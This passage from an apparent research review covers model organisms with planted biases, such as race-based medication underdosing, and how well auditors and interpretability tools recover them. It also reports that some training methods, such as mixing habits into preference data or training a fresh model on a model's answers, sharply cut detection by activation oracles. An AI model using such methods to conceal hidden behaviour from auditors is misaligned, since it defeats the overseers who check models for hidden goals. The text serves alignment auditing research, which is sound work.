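| DPO, merged | 0.970 | 0.987 | 0.983 | 58 of 315 |

DPO did better than imitation for all three biases, mainly because the models kept more of their medical accuracy. Merging scored highest, but only by 0.003 to 0.012. Some gain was to be expected because merging moves a model towards the original, and the score measures closeness to the original.

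Mixing chats into the training data made the models' written reasoning easier to tell from the original model's in all six comparisons. In one case, the models had picked up the use of bullet points from the chats. Researchers usually mix in other data to weaken the offset from narrow training, but these models had hardly any readable offset to begin with.

#### What the auditor recovered

The auditor, Google's open model Gemma-4-31B, started with ten of the fine-tuned model's answers and could request more. Another model graded the auditor's description of the bias on a scale of 1 to 5. Across the 163 successful models, the auditor did best on the race bias and worst on the age bias.

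Wang and colleagues added three tools to this basic audit: honesty steering, an SAE and the *Jacobian lens*. The Jacobian lens is a variant of the logit lens that corrects for how later layers typically transform an activation. All three tools raised the average grade for the race bias. For the age bias, they hindered the audit more than they helped, and steering lowered the average grade by 0.21 points.

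In one model with the race bias, for example, the Jacobian lens returned words including "Asians", "dosage" and "minimal". The auditor used these to identify underdosing, and its average grade rose from 3.44 to 4.44. In one model with the age bias, steering produced an answer that mentioned lithium, a drug that wasn't in the question. In one run the auditor used its whole budget investigating a supposed link between bipolar disorder and lithium, and the average grade fell from 3.11 to 1.00.

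The models' written reasoning may explain much of the difference between biases. Models with the race bias cited the patient's race in 79% of their biased answers, compared with 44% for gender and 9% for age. Models that cited the characteristic more often were easier to audit without tools, with a correlation of 0.79, although part of this may reflect the large differences between the three biases. The tools were therefore most useful where the model's text already revealed the bias. An anchored model that never mentions the slot machine when it estimates the pelican's weight would be more like the models with the age bias.

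### General quality and what tools recover

Models with the same planted behaviour can differ greatly in how easily tools reveal it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained models with about a billion parameters to have one of three harmless habits: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food or a fixation on submarines. They used up to seven training methods per habit and adjusted them so that each produced the habit about equally often. The success of activation oracles and other tools still varied widely between training methods, and the ranking of those methods changed from habit to habit.

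Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of these models and found that the logit lens revealed more about the habit in models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). This is surprising because a planted habit could plausibly stand out more in a damaged model. One possible reason is that damage also makes the activations harder to read as words.

The correlation is not strong evidence that general quality itself matters. DPO models tended to do better than imitation-trained ones both on MMLU and with the logit lens, which accounts for most of the relationship. The correlation also appeared only when the lens was applied to the model's own activations. It was 0.16 when the lens was applied to the difference from the base model, and slightly negative for activation oracles.

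Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in another collection, in which models follow a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car. Models with better general abilities seemed easier to audit, but this was equally true for an auditor that saw only ten of their decisions and used no tools, and those abilities can't have helped that auditor. The correlation arose because simple rules were easier to guess and also did less damage to general abilities when planted. It disappeared once the researchers controlled for the rule's complexity.

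In the clinical models, the direction of the relationship between model quality and what the tools recovered depended on the bias. For the race bias, models with higher medical accuracy yielded more relevant words from the Jacobian lens (a correlation of 0.49), but for the gender bias, models with better chat quality yielded fewer (−0.40). Of 60 correlations between quality measures and the auditor's grades, only one remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The quality of a model organism may therefore affect what a tool recovers, but nobody could yet use it to predict the result for a new bias.

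### Planted and naturally learned biases

The main objection to this approach is that planted biases may be unlike those models pick up in ordinary training. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that their documents stated the model's objective outright, which probably made it easier to find. A natural objective may never appear in the training data. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) argues that the field needs more natural model organisms. Planting a bias can also damage a model or leave a readable offset in its activations.

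Better training methods address part of this objection. Szablewski and colleagues mixed some examples of each habit into the preference data that OLMo's developers had used for the original model, so the model learned the habit along with everything else. Activation oracles identified the habit in only 10.8% of attempts on these models. They also trained a fresh model from a different family on the answers of a model that already had the habit. This reduced the oracles' average success rate from 41.1% to 16.3%, possibly because the new model learned from ordinary-looking answers instead of artificial training texts.

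Adding unrelated data hid the habit less reliably than Minder and colleagues' results had suggested. In Szablewski and colleagues' eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the habit harder to find in two, easier to find in two, and made little difference in four.

These results support the objection as much as they answer it. If success can fall by more than half when only the training method changes, a success rate measured on one kind of model organism is weak evidence about natural biases. A tool that fails on planted biases might still find natural ones, because the failure may be due to the way researchers planted the bias. The logit lens, for example, did better on the less damaged models.

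Even with improved methods, a tool that detects a new link may miss a small change in an existing one. Wang and colleagues created a link between race and dosage that the original model barely had, whereas Owusu and colleagues found that base models already show anchoring. Fine-tuning that strengthens anchoring can therefore build on an existing pathway.

In Gupta and colleagues' October experiment, training on ordinary assistant examples made a Llama base model follow cues. The researchers knew what had changed because they had measured it before and after training, but they hadn't written the bias into the training data. Such a model would test an auditor more fairly than one trained on documents about its own faults.

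### A model organism for anchoring

None of the model organisms in these studies has a planted numerical anchoring bias. Some of the 52 reward-model flaws involve numbers, such as adding needless decimal places, but these are not responses to a number in the prompt.

Wang and colleagues' design would be easy to adapt to anchoring. Prompts in the trigger set could contain the slot machine's 114, and those in the counterfactual set could contain a string of X characters instead. DPO would then favour estimates closer to the anchor. Because the starting model already anchors, the training would succeed only if it made the shift towards the anchor larger and changed answers to prompts without an anchor very little. The training would also need both high and low anchors, or the model might learn to give higher estimates whenever it sees a number.

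Such a model could also test claims about where a bias is located, which existing audits do not test. An experimenter could confine the LoRA adapter to a few layers and ask the auditor which layers had changed, or compare several models that anchor equally strongly but have adapters in different places. The experimenter would know only which weights had changed, since the altered layers might act through attention heads elsewhere in the network. Patching and ablation would still be needed to identify those heads.
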